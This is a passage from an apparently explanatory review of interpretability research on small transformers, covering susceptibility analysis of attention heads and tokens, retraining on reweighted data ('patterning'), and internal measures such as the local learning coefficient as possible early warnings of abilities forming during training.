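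The bracket finding is weaker. In the token-level analysis, closing brackets have clearly negative scores on the third principal component in both layers, but the other token categories differ between the layers. Five heads have positive loadings, and earlier work had linked three of them (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) to predicting closing brackets. Another, 1:4, seems to specialise in verbs with particles and in the "://" and later "/" of web addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest that these patterns could count as generalised brackets, but a definition that broad would make the finding hard to disprove. They acknowledge that the match is less clear than for induction.

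### Where the heads' names came from

PCA groups the heads but doesn't name the groups. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* named them by ablating heads and checking which predictions got worse. Ablating heads 1:0 to 1:5 mainly harmed the prediction of n-grams (particular sequences of tokens) and skip n-grams (the same with gaps), so the paper calls these heads "multigram heads". It calls the heads involved in predicting matching closing brackets "Dyck heads", after a mathematical term for sequences of balanced brackets.

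The PCA result therefore matches a known answer. This is some evidence for the method, because the PCA had no access to the labels and ablation is a very different measurement. But Baker and colleagues knew what they hoped to see, and they included induction patterns among the six categories they used to describe the scores. Without the labels, an analyst would still have found five heads that stood apart, and might have noticed the repeated pairs by reading the most extreme tokens. But the matrix would not have shown that 0:1 attends to the previous token or that 1:6 copies. Learning this requires looking at attention patterns and intervening.

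### Grouping tokens in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues used the same kind of table to group rows instead of columns. In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, they measured the responses of 32 components to 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of thirteen Pile subsets. Each token thus became a point in 32-dimensional space.

The first principal component again dominated, with 71% of the variance. They removed it by subtracting the average of each row, so that only differences between components remained. They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer points. A cluster in this network of links is a set of tokens with many links inside it and few leading out. The measure for this is conductance:

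conductance = (weight of the links leaving the set) / (total weight of the links at its members).

A set with a total weight of 100, of which 10 leads outside, has a conductance of 0.1. To find sets with low conductance, the researchers picked a random token, ranked the others by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the starting token would visit them, and cut the ranking where conductance was lowest. They discarded sets of fewer than 20 tokens. If a set contained nearly every token the walk could reach, they assumed it lay in the dense middle of the cloud and put its tokens aside. They repeated this until almost no tokens remained, which gave 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each. Together the clusters cover at most about two-thirds of the data.

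Some clusters separate different uses of one token. An asterisk belongs to one set of clusters when it means multiplication and to another when it marks italics. An opening bracket after a function name is clustered separately from one that introduces option (a) in a list. Other clusters join different tokens with the same role, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Clusters also form chains, as in HTML, where separate clusters cover the opening angle bracket, the tag name, the attributes and the parts of the closing tag.

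The evidence doesn't quite support calling all 510 clusters interpretable. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also show 30 random members of each of twelve clusters and judge whether each member fits its cluster's theme. More than 90% fit in seven of the twelve, including every cluster the researchers had picked at random. Only one cluster, about capital letters in names and abbreviations, fell clearly below 75%. Twelve is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen several of these clusters as illustrations. In the full list, one cluster has no description, and another covers full stops in various roles other than ending a sentence.

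An interpretable cluster also may reveal little about the network. For example, one cluster consists of "States" after "United", which a text search could find. Clusters that split one token by function or join different tokens are more informative, because a search for identical words would not produce them.

As a control, Gordon and colleagues repeated the measurement with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights, so that the loss no longer influenced which weight settings they sampled. The procedure still found 288 clusters, more than half as many as with posterior sampling. These clusters were smaller (567 tokens on average) and contained less varied tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. Sampling from the posterior therefore helps, especially in finding the more interesting distinctions. But since so many clusters appear without it,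 the number of clusters alone is weak evidence for the theory behind susceptibilities.

### Matches with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into features, which often respond to recognisable patterns in text. Gordon and colleagues asked whether their clusters corresponded to any of these features. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used autoencoders with 32,768 features each for three layers of Pythia-70M.

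For each cluster, the researchers took up to 30 examples and looked at the features with the highest average activation on the clustered token. A feature counted as active on that token if its value was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values over the surrounding 60 tokens. A cluster had a match if one of these features was active in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. To check that the matching features weren't active everywhere, the researchers tested them on 20 other clusters chosen at random, where almost all were active less than 5% of the time. For example, in the cluster of opening brackets after function names in algebra problems, the matching feature was active in 93.3% of the examples, against 4.3% in the other clusters.

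A match can still be loose. In the full list, feature 1074 of layer 3 matches five clusters: a letter in the names of certain code functions, "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem, the variable v after "Let", a formatting command in scientific papers, and part of the addresses in Enron's emails. Perhaps these have something in common that the descriptions miss. Either way, the 259 matched clusters are not 259 separate features that both methods found.

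A cluster without a match may still reflect a real pattern, and the autoencoder may not have missed it. The feature might be in another layer, or the smaller model might have learned something that the larger one represents differently. The 80% rule also makes broad clusters harder to match. One unmatched cluster contains the prepositions "to", "on", "by", "in" and "for" after certain phrases. If an autoencoder had a separate feature for each preposition, none would reach 80%. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features usually describe one token, whereas their method puts each token in only one cluster.

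A good match makes it less likely that the clusters are accidents of one technique, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern, because neither method intervenes on the computation. Both models also learned from the Pile, so the two techniques may be detecting the same regularity in that text rather than the same mechanism.

### Larger models and the choice of rows and columns

Gordon and colleagues also measured the responses of five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to the same tokens. They kept the 510 clusters from the smallest model and calculated their conductance using the new responses. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens, so the groups persist to some extent in larger models. But comparison with random sets is a weak test, because tokens as similar as occurrences of "States" after "United" would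 probably stay close under almost any measurement.

When Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models from scratch, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, with 249 in the largest model. Most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so the lower count looks like a limit of the method. The researchers suggest that sampling becomes harder, distances become noisier in higher dimensions, and responses to many modes blur together. They think recovering more clusters may require applying techniques like those behind sparse autoencoders to the responses themselves.

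Baker and colleagues have similar doubts about their own technique. They don't expect PCA alone to find interesting structure in larger models, and they call it an open question whether more sophisticated analysis will.

The results also depend on which rows an analyst includes. Shifting the training data toward ordinary web pages hardly distinguishes the sixteen heads of the small network, perhaps because such pages already make up a large part of the Pile. For head 0:0, the positive token responses to web pages add up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so they nearly cancel in the response to the whole dataset. Using a separate row for each token avoids this cancellation, but PCA still can't reveal a function that the probe text never exercises, such as how a head handles Python when the text consists of court opinions.

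The choice of columns limits the method in a similar way. If half of a head's weights serve one function and half serve another, the matrix has one column for both, and the head's responses mix the two. If a function is spread over many heads, each column contains only a trace of it, which the common pattern can easily hide. Dividing the heads into smaller parts could help, but each added column requires more sampling.

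## Retraining on changed data to test predicted responses

Testing what a susceptibility predicts requires changing the data, training a new network and examining its internals. Wang and Murfet did this in *Patterning* (January 2026). They first chose a change they wanted inside a network, then calculated which data should produce it and retrained.

### From a wanted change to a set of data weights

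To first order, and leaving out a factor of nβ, the response to a data shift is a matrix multiplication:

dμ = χ dh.

Here dh lists how much weight each kind of data gains or loses, dμ lists the resulting changes in the components' average extra loss, and χ is the response matrix, this time with components in the rows. Patterning means choosing dμ and solving for dh.

Two heads and two kinds of token from the invented table in the last section are enough to show how this works.

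| | Repeated pair | New word ending |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1:0 | 6 | 4 |
| Head 1:6 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose we want to raise the value for head 1:0 by 1 and lower the value for head 1:6 by 1. Solving 6a + 4b = 1 and 4a + 6b = −1 gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so repeated pairs gain weight and new word endings lose the same amount. Raising both values by 1 would take a = b = 0.1. Separating the heads takes a shift five times as large because they respond very similarly to the data.

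Real response matrices have a few components and thousands of tokens. Many reweightings then have the same first-order effect, and no reweighting may reach the target exactly. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, χ†, covers both cases. It gives the smallest reweighting (by sum of squares) that reaches the target or, failing that, comes as close as possible. In terms of the modes of the matrix,

dh = χ† dμ = sum over modes of (1/σ) (u · dμ) v,

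where each mode pairs a pattern u over the components with a pattern v over the data, and σ is its strength. If the target is a single pattern u, the solution is the matching v, so each token's weight should change in proportion to its score on that mode.

Dividing by σ makes weak modes hard to use. In the example, the strengths are 10 and 2. If sampling error turned both 4s into 5s, the weaker strength would drop to 1, the calculated shift would double to (1, −1), and the real heads would move twice as far as intended. Elliott and Murfet recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ) (ridge regularisation). With λ = 4, the calculated shift is 0.25 with the correct matrix and 0.20 with the faulty one, so the error hardly matters, but the heads move only half as far as intended. This trade-off is awkward for localisation because the weak modes are the ones that distinguish the heads.

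### Speeding up and blocking the induction circuit

For their first experiment, Wang and Murfet returned to the network with 3 million parameters and targeted its second principal component, which separates the induction circuit from the other heads. In a biology abstract they show, rare technical terms get strongly negative scores on this component only from their second appearance onward.

They used a modified version of the formula. They gave tokens scoring below −2 a weight of a in the loss, kept a weight of 1 for tokens scoring above 0, and used a sliding scale for those in between. This changed only the induction side of the pattern and left the word endings at the other end alone. They set a to 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks with each setting. Scoring tokens took so much computation that they did it for only about 4,000 training steps' worth of text, which they reused for up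 to about 20,000 steps. Even this took roughly 500 times as much computation as training the original network.

To see whether the circuit had formed, they used the prefix matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence.

| Weight a | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second principal component (one network each) |
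|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely prevented | 0.98% |
| 1 (unchanged) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. The circuit therefore changed in the predicted direction both when the researchers removed the tokens and when they emphasised them. However, the values in the last column drop when the circuit is missing but don't rise with the number of induction heads.

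As a side effect, setting a = 0 also changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original text, the unweighted network had the lowest loss and the network with a = 0 had the highest, but this comparison used one network per setting.

The networks with a = 1 saw the same reused text, so the reuse can't explain the differences. The January version of *Patterning* reports no control that gives the same set of weights to randomly chosen tokens. Such a control would test whether removing any comparable amount of training signal holds the circuit back. Induction heads would probably still form under this control, since many repeated pairs would keep their weight. A general loss of training signal also doesn't easily explain the heads that formed early.

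A text search for repeated pairs would be a stronger baseline. Anyone who knows what an induction head does could guess that a network will not learn to complete repeated pairs if they are excluded from its loss. If reweighting the tokens found by the search worked equally well, the susceptibilities would have identified the right tokens but would not have been needed to find them.

The experiment provides even less evidence about which heads implement the circuit. Shuffling the labels of the sixteen heads in the response matrix would leave every token's score and weight unchanged, so the retrained networks would be identical. Their success therefore can't show that the loadings identified the right heads. It supports the data half of the mode, while the evidence for the head half is still the match with earlier ablations. A new random initialization can also put the circuit in different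 heads, so the retrained networks may have no counterpart of head 1:6 to check.

One could test localisation directly by continuing to train the same network on slightly shifted data, so that each head keeps its identity. One could then compare the measured change in each head's average extra loss with the predicted response. *Patterning* doesn't report such a test.

### Shrinking one pattern and growing another

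In an appendix, Wang and Murfet checked a more basic premise, that changing a pattern in the data changes how the network's responses are organised. They edited the text by hand instead of using the pseudo-inverse. They plotted each token's vector of responses as a point on a plane using UMAP, which is designed to keep similar points close together. For the original network, the spacing tokens form a "fin", ordered by how many spacing tokens come before them.

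The researchers collapsed long runs of spaces in the training text and trained a new network. When they measured this network on the original text, the fin had smeared out. They then edited the closing curly brackets, replacing each one, with probability one half, with a run of 1 to 50 brackets. The network trained on this text had a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets, and its loss on the original text was almost unchanged.

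The spacing result is cleaner than the bracket result because the researchers measured both networks on the same text. For the brackets, they measured the new network on the edited text, which has many long runs that are rare in the original. The old network might also have shown some sort of fin on that text, but the paper doesn't plot this.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The other main experiment in *Patterning* uses a task from a separate group, Li and colleagues (2025). A small transformer reads up to 40 parentheses and has to decide whether they are correctly nested. The training set leaves out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't correctly nested, such as "))((". A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. When tested on the omitted sequences, a network that checks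 nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while one that compares counts accepts them and scores near 0.

Both algorithms reach zero training loss, so in theory the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) has the higher posterior probability. The response matrix has two rows, one for the LLC of each solution, and a column for each training sequence. To favour nesting, the target lowers its LLC and raises that of counting. If the two rows are equally large, the pseudo-inverse gives

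weight change for sequence x ∝ χ(x, counting) − χ(x, nesting).

The researchers measured these responses for 1,024 sequences in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, then compared the three networks that scored highest on the omitted sequences with the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end, and giving them more weight should raise the LLC of nesting. "Almost equal" sequences have counts of opening and closing parentheses that differ by two, and at most points in the sequence there have been more closing than opening parentheses so far. Giving these sequences more weight should raise the LLC of counting. Some correctly nested sequences had slightly more extreme responses, but the researchers set these sequences aside because they couldn't easily interpret them.

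The researchers generated thousands of new sequences of each kind and used them to replace other incorrect examples. Both algorithms reject all the new sequences, so the new examples are consistent with both. They trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted shift | Measured LLCs | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested | Toward counting | Higher for nesting, about the same for counting | 0.004 |
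| More almost equal | Toward nesting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

The almost nested result is the most impressive in the paper. All 100 networks learned to count, though one might have expected training on near misses to make them check nesting more carefully.

The almost equal data also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but it lowered the LLC of counting, which the researchers had meant to raise. They suggest that the change was too large for a first-order prediction. The effect was also weaker than that of the almost nested data, even though the added sequences made up about 36% of the training set rather than 18%. They attribute the weaker effect to almost equal sequences already being common. Among 100,000 random sequences, about 3,700 are almost equal and only about 500 are almost nested.

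A random control would help here too, such as replacing the same number of incorrect examples with duplicates of other randomly chosen ones. General disruption might account for part of the rise from 0.310 to 0.497, because the almost equal dataset lost two-thirds of its original incorrect examples. But it can't explain why two changes to the data moved the networks in opposite directions.

The experiment shows that responses measured in trained networks can help predict which algorithm new networks will learn. But the researchers first needed examples of both solutions, which they told apart using the omitted sequences. The results also don't locate an algorithm in a particular part of the network, because the LLCs describe the whole model.

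### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Wang and Murfet assume that training tends to find solutions with high posterior probability, so that they can apply a theory about the posterior to actual training. They cite some theoretical and empirical support for the assumption, but call it a hypothesis, not a theorem, and count their own results as further evidence for it.

The assumption can't be exactly right for the parentheses task. If solutions A and B have equal loss, then apart from smaller terms the posterior odds in favour of A are

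n^(LLC of B − LLC of A).

The training set has 200,000 examples, so an LLC difference of 1 would make the solution with the lower LLC about 200,000 times as probable as the other. Training on the original data instead produced a mixture of the two solutions. The neglected terms or nearly equal LLCs could explain this, but Li and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on the random starting weights, which are not part of the posterior.

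A weaker version of the assumption is more plausible: raising one solution's LLC relative to the other's makes gradient descent less likely to find that solution. The results from both modified datasets fit this if we use the LLCs the researchers measured afterwards rather than the ones they aimed for. But two datasets for one synthetic task provide only limited evidence.

The induction experiment hardly tests the assumption. Removing the loss on repeated pairs also removes the gradients that would train a network to complete them, which is enough to keep the circuit from forming. The shift was also far from infinitesimal. The researchers measured a direction at the end of training and applied it from the first step, setting some weights to zero or four times their normal size.

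### Reweighting a reward model's training data

Wang and colleagues tried patterning on their 9-billion-parameter reward model, which tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. They measured responses on a benchmark of paired right and wrong answers. The longer or more formatted answer is right in the Easy part and wrong in the Hard part, while the two answers match in style in the Normal part. The researchers aimed to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, and used the pseudo-inverse to convert this target into weights for 74,508 training pairs. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

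Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on Normal fell by 1.5 points, although the target included a lower loss there. The researchers chose the target and its strength by trying several and checking the results on this benchmark and another, so this isn't a clean test of a prediction made in advance. They also say that the shift was well outside the linear range. By their account, they got a direction from the theory and found empirically that it still worked for a shift of this size.

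The researchers did run a control that matched the scale of the patterning weights but based them only on the difference in length between the two answers. In a single run, accuracy on Hard reached 72.0%, but accuracy on Easy fell sharply to 46.3% and accuracy on the other benchmark fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning. So patterning did more than penalise length. The control wasn't random and the researchers hadn't tuned it, so a better length rule might have come closer to patterning's results.

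A follow-up experiment gives good causal evidence about the effect of particular training data. Patterning had cut the model's Easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous by 44.1 points. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal, because patterning had given these pairs very low weights. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop in accuracy shrank to 13.3 points.

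The weights also raised accuracy on Hard in other models, without any new measurements. The gain was 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family, 13.6 points in one with 27 billion parameters, and only 2.8 points in a model from a different family. These models don't share a common set of heads, so what transferred was mostly information about the training pairs.

### How this differs from ablating the finished network

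Zeroing head 1:6 shows whether one trained network depends on that head. Retraining without repeated pairs shows whether a network needs those pairs to develop an induction circuit anywhere in the network. Neither result implies the other, because a network may rely on a head that it could have developed from quite different data, and a circuit may need a certain kind of data to form even though no single head in it is essential.

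Retraining also has a backup problem. If two kinds of text both teach a skill, removing just one may have no effect, just as ablating one of two redundant heads may have none. Retraining also produces a new network each time, so a fair comparison needs several random initializations, whereas an ablation can be repeated on the same weights.

Wang and Murfet took part in all the patterning experiments above, so evidence from other groups would be valuable. Wang and colleagues cite *Infusion* (2026), in which Rosser and colleagues used influence functions to edit a small fraction of the training documents and changed the behaviour of retrained models in targeted ways. This independently supports the idea that the effects of data can be predicted, but the edits targeted behaviours, not circuits. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland mentions initial validation of Bayesian influence functions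 on retraining benchmarks, though this also comes from Timaeus. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* is more relevant to localisation. It followed the same head through fine-tuning, so its design could be combined with a susceptibility measured before fine-tuning.

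## Measuring internal structure during training

Retraining experiments compare finished networks. Researchers can also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and measure each copy to see when a circuit forms. If they could detect a circuit's parts before the network can use them, they would have warning of an ability that nobody has yet observed.

A structure can exist "before it appears in behaviour" in two senses. In the first, the structure forms earlier in training than the ability. At step 5,000, for example, a network might fail to complete a repeated pair such as "Prior Art" in any text, although some of its heads already pass along the information an induction circuit will need. In the second, the structure is dormant. A finished network might have a complete induction circuit, but its users have only given it texts without repeated pairs. Better test inputs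 would reveal the circuit in the second case, but they can't reveal the ability in the first because it doesn't exist yet. Studies of checkpoints mostly concern the first sense, and they track simple abilities such as copying and arithmetic.

### An addition circuit that formed before the test loss fell

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) provides the clearest case. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get unseen ones right. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113), using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, to generalise to the others.

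They then worked out the finished network's algorithm. It turns each number into angles, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and scores every candidate answer c by a weighted version of

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes five values, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. For wrong answers the cosines partly cancel. An answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998 from frequency 14 but −0.990 from frequency 35, and its total is about 1.4.

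This allowed the researchers to ablate frequencies instead of heads. They wrote the logits for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves and set some of the waves to zero. The restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only those frequencies. Removing them should barely increase the loss of a memorising network, because its solution is spread over all frequencies, but should greatly increase the loss of a network that uses the algorithm.

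| Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Continues to fall |

The circuit therefore began to form about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Comparing its formation with the loss gives better evidence than comparing it with accuracy, because small improvements can lower the loss without changing accuracy.

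However, both measures can be computed from the network's logits for all the pairs and the five frequencies, without looking inside the network. So the circuit formed before the ordinary test loss improved, but other measures of behaviour could have detected it by then. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated two weight matrices were on a few frequencies. This concentration rose sharply only in the last phase, when performance on unseen pairs improved. The total size of the weights fell earlier, but an observer couldn't have inferred from that alone that the network was learning to add.

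### Why the mechanism had to come first

Calculating the restricted loss requires knowing that the network uses waves and which frequencies they have. There are 56 distinct frequencies, so there are nearly four million possible sets of five. Because 113 is prime, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another. Nanda and colleagues found the five by analysing the finished network, then went back to the earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues describe this as the typical way to derive such progress measures.

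The method can explain a transition afterwards, but it couldn't have predicted this one. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen. Their work could still help with the next network trained on the same task. An observer who expected the network to use waves could track all 56 frequencies from the start of training and watch for a few to stand out. This would forecast the algorithm the network will learn, but only if someone had already worked out that algorithm in another network.

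Theory can sometimes predict a change without tracking the circuit. Barez and colleagues cite an account of grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, in which weight decay (a steady pressure towards smaller weights) favours the more efficient one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that already generalises goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data. The account predicts which circuit the network will end up using, which is easier than predicting the training step at which an ability will appear.

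### Stages in a language model's complexity

One can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) without knowing the mechanism. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed it through the training of the same 3-million-parameter network that Baker and colleagues later studied. Their reason for expecting it to change in stages is a result about the posterior. Apart from smaller terms, the posterior favours the solution with the lowest

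F = n · loss + LLC · log n,

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another's but an LLC 10 higher. The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 9,100, and then the more accurate one takes over. If gradient descent behaves similarly, the LLC should change as the network moves from one kind of solution to another. Hoogland and colleagues therefore treated plateaus in the LLC as boundaries between stages, and looked for what else changed in each.

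| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions based on the current token |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, better use of earlier text |
| 17,000 to the end | No significant change |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, but Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the stages coincide with changes in structure and behaviour. They smooth the LLC curve and then place boundaries where its slope is close to zero, so later checkpoints affect where earlier boundaries fall. The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for calling a slope zero. Even a clear boundary shows only that something large has changed, not what it was.

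The LLC can still be useful for noticing a change that the ordinary loss doesn't show. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its LLC fell markedly while it kept improving on typical inputs. But it was getting worse on unusually large inputs, and many of its normalisation weights were shrinking to zero. The LLC didn't fall before this change, however, and suitable test inputs would also have revealed the change.

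A better candidate for an early signal in the language model is composition, which is the degree to which one head reads from the directions another head writes to. For a first-layer head a and a second-layer head b, the score for b's keys is

‖W_QK(b) · W_OV(a)‖ / (‖W_QK(b)‖ · ‖W_OV(a)‖),

where W_QK(b) combines the query and key matrices of b, W_OV(a) combines the value and output matrices of a, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of a matrix. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns.

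That is a little too strong. During the same steps, some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token, and the network was learning common short sequences, which may also require previous-token heads. The early composition might have served this simpler ability first, and the induction circuit might have used it later. The researchers also knew from the finished network which heads to follow. The score needs only the weights, and there are just 64 pairs of heads, so one could rank every pair at step 5,000 and check whether the highest-scoring pairs later form the circuit.

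### A solution that appears and then fades

Structure that forms early in training doesn't always last. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of noisy examples, where each sequence followed one of M fixed linear rules. A network can learn ridge regression, which works for any linear rule, or it can memorise the M rules and give more weight to those that fit the examples.

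In a simplified one-dimensional version, suppose the memorised rules have slopes of 1 and −1, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.5. With the paper's noise level, a memorising network estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, while ridge regression gives 0.44. The memorised answer is better if the rule is one of the two, but bad if the true slope is 0.5.

For intermediate values of M, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and then towards memorisation. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose. An analyst who found the general solution at an early checkpoint would have been wrong to expect it in the finished model. Carroll and colleagues attribute this sequence to the same trade-off between loss and complexity, and report that LLC measurements support their explanation.

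They found the transition using only the networks' behaviour. They recorded each network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences, which gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint, and applied PCA to all the checkpoints of all the networks together. The second principal component tracked the difference between ridge regression and memorisation, although neither was an input to the analysis. An internal measurement should therefore have to outperform a careful analysis of outputs before anyone concludes that it reveals something behaviour doesn't.

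### Maps of the response matrix

Susceptibilities give more detail than the LLC of the whole network because they vary by head and by token. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how the sixteen heads of the 3-million-parameter network responded to 260,000 tokens. They used UMAP to map the responses at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, and plotted the average response to each kind of token throughout training.

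The maps show a long, thin body because most of the variation is common to all heads. This common pattern accounts for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. The body thickens as the heads begin to differ. At step 9,000, induction patterns are still mixed with other tokens, but by step 17,500 they lie along one side, opposite the word endings. Among induction tokens, the second principal component's share of the variance rises from 2.3% to 6.4% between these two checkpoints, so UMAP distortion alone doesn't explain the thickening.

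The curves give a finer timeline. The heads' average responses to induction patterns begin to drift around step 2,000 and start changing rapidly sometime before step 10,000. To measure the ability, Wang and colleagues refer to the earlier study's in-context learning score, which compares the loss late in a text with the loss near its start. That score and the induction heads' attention to the right token both change mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The slow drift in responses therefore begins about 6,500 steps before the main change in the score, but the rapid change has no clear lead. The separation on the map appears only at a checkpoint where the ability has already formed.

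The figure of 6,500 steps is the gap between the first movement of one curve and the main rise of another, and measuring this way can show a lead even when neither curve is ahead. For example, two identical S-shaped (logistic) curves that are halfway up at step 10,000, with a time scale of 2,000 steps, would both reach 5% of their height at about step 4,100. Dating the first curve by its 5% point and the second by its halfway point would make the first appear to lead by 5,900 steps.

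The drift may not be specific to induction either, since responses to most kinds of token were changing between steps 900 and 9,000. However, composition between the circuit's heads also began to rise around step 2,000, which supports an early signal and makes it less likely that the drift is sampling noise. A comparison with the loss on the induction tokens at the same checkpoints would settle the timing, but the paper does not include it.

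The spacing tokens are a more interesting discovery because Wang and colleagues hadn't known to look for them. The average response to these tokens begins to fall around step 1,000. By step 9,000 a group of them has separated from the main body, and by step 17,500 it has rejoined as the "fin" of tokens that follow runs of spaces. The researchers infer that the network develops some way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they have no mechanistic account.

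They also don't show how the loss on these tokens changed as the fin formed. The network may have learned to predict long runs of spaces before, during or after the change in the map, so the spacing fin provides no evidence that either change came first. Sorting the losses at each checkpoint by the number of preceding spaces would be an easy way to find out.

Three further training runs gave maps with the same overall layout and similar curves for the average responses, even though the induction circuit uses different heads in each run. In two of the three, however, the spacing tokens never separated from the main body, so their separation at step 9,000 isn't necessary for the fin to form. Wang and colleagues guarded against some UMAP artefacts by varying its settings and ignoring shapes that didn't appear in every version.

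Baker and colleagues' analysis of whole datasets over training doesn't add evidence about timing, because it compares early checkpoints against patterns that late checkpoints helped to form. They offer it as a check that the groups of heads are robust, which is reasonable. One also couldn't use its head loadings from one run to monitor another, since the circuit may form in different heads. The kinds of token involved would transfer more easily.

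### What an early-warning test needs

To show that an internal measure gives early warning of a behavioural change, researchers would have to choose the measure and an alarm threshold using some training runs, then apply both unchanged to new runs. At each checkpoint, they could use only that checkpoint and earlier ones. They would also need to use the same rule to date the internal change and the behavioural change.

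The behavioural measure has to be as sensitive as the internal one. Suppose the probability of "Art" after the second "Prior" rises from 0.001 to 0.30 while "Work" stays at 0.40. Accuracy on this token stays at zero because "Work" is still more likely, but the loss falls from 6.9 to 1.2. Almost any gradual internal measure would detect this improvement before accuracy did, but so would the log-probability, which can be measured without examining the network's internals.

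The test also needs runs in which the ability never develops, to measure how often the alarm goes off falsely. The false-alarm rate matters most when few of the monitored abilities will appear. If 5 of 100 appear, an alarm that catches 95% of them and goes off falsely for 20% of the other 95 will give about 5 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Suitable runs already exist for induction. Hoogland and colleagues trained one-layer transformers, which can't form the induction circuit, and Wang and Murfet's reweighted training data almost entirely prevented it from forming.

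| Measure | Lead over behaviour | Behavioural baseline | Use of hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | About 8,000 epochs | Test loss | Frequencies from the finished network |
| LLC stages (Hoogland and colleagues) | None claimed | Several scores, including losses | Smoothing with later checkpoints |
| Composition (Hoogland and colleagues) | Possibly several thousand steps | In-context learning score | Heads chosen from the finished network |
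| Responses to induction patterns (Wang and colleagues) | Between none and 6,500 steps | In-context learning score | Pattern known in advance |
| Responses to spacing tokens (Wang and colleagues) | Unknown | None | Group noticed in the maps |
| Dataset trajectories (Baker and colleagues) | Not tested | None | All checkpoints analysed together |

Nanda and colleagues come closest to meeting the requirement for a behavioural baseline, and the LLC studies come closest to working without a known mechanism. Several of the findings recur across training runs, which is good evidence that they aren't accidents. But repeating an analysis on new runs is different from predicting what those runs will do. None of these studies sets an alarm threshold, so none has a false-alarm rate.

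Susceptibilities and the local learning coefficient are harder to estimate at early checkpoints, where the weights may be far from any minimum of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by keeping the samples close to the checkpoint, but they warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

The sampler's downhill drift could also let the internal measurement detect an ability before it appears in the network's behaviour, by carrying the samples towards whatever the network is about to learn. One control is to train a copy of the network further, using the same amount of computation, and then test its behaviour. If that reveals the ability just as early, the internal measurement provides no extra warning, though it might still show which heads are involved.

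## Detecting learned goals before behaviour shows them

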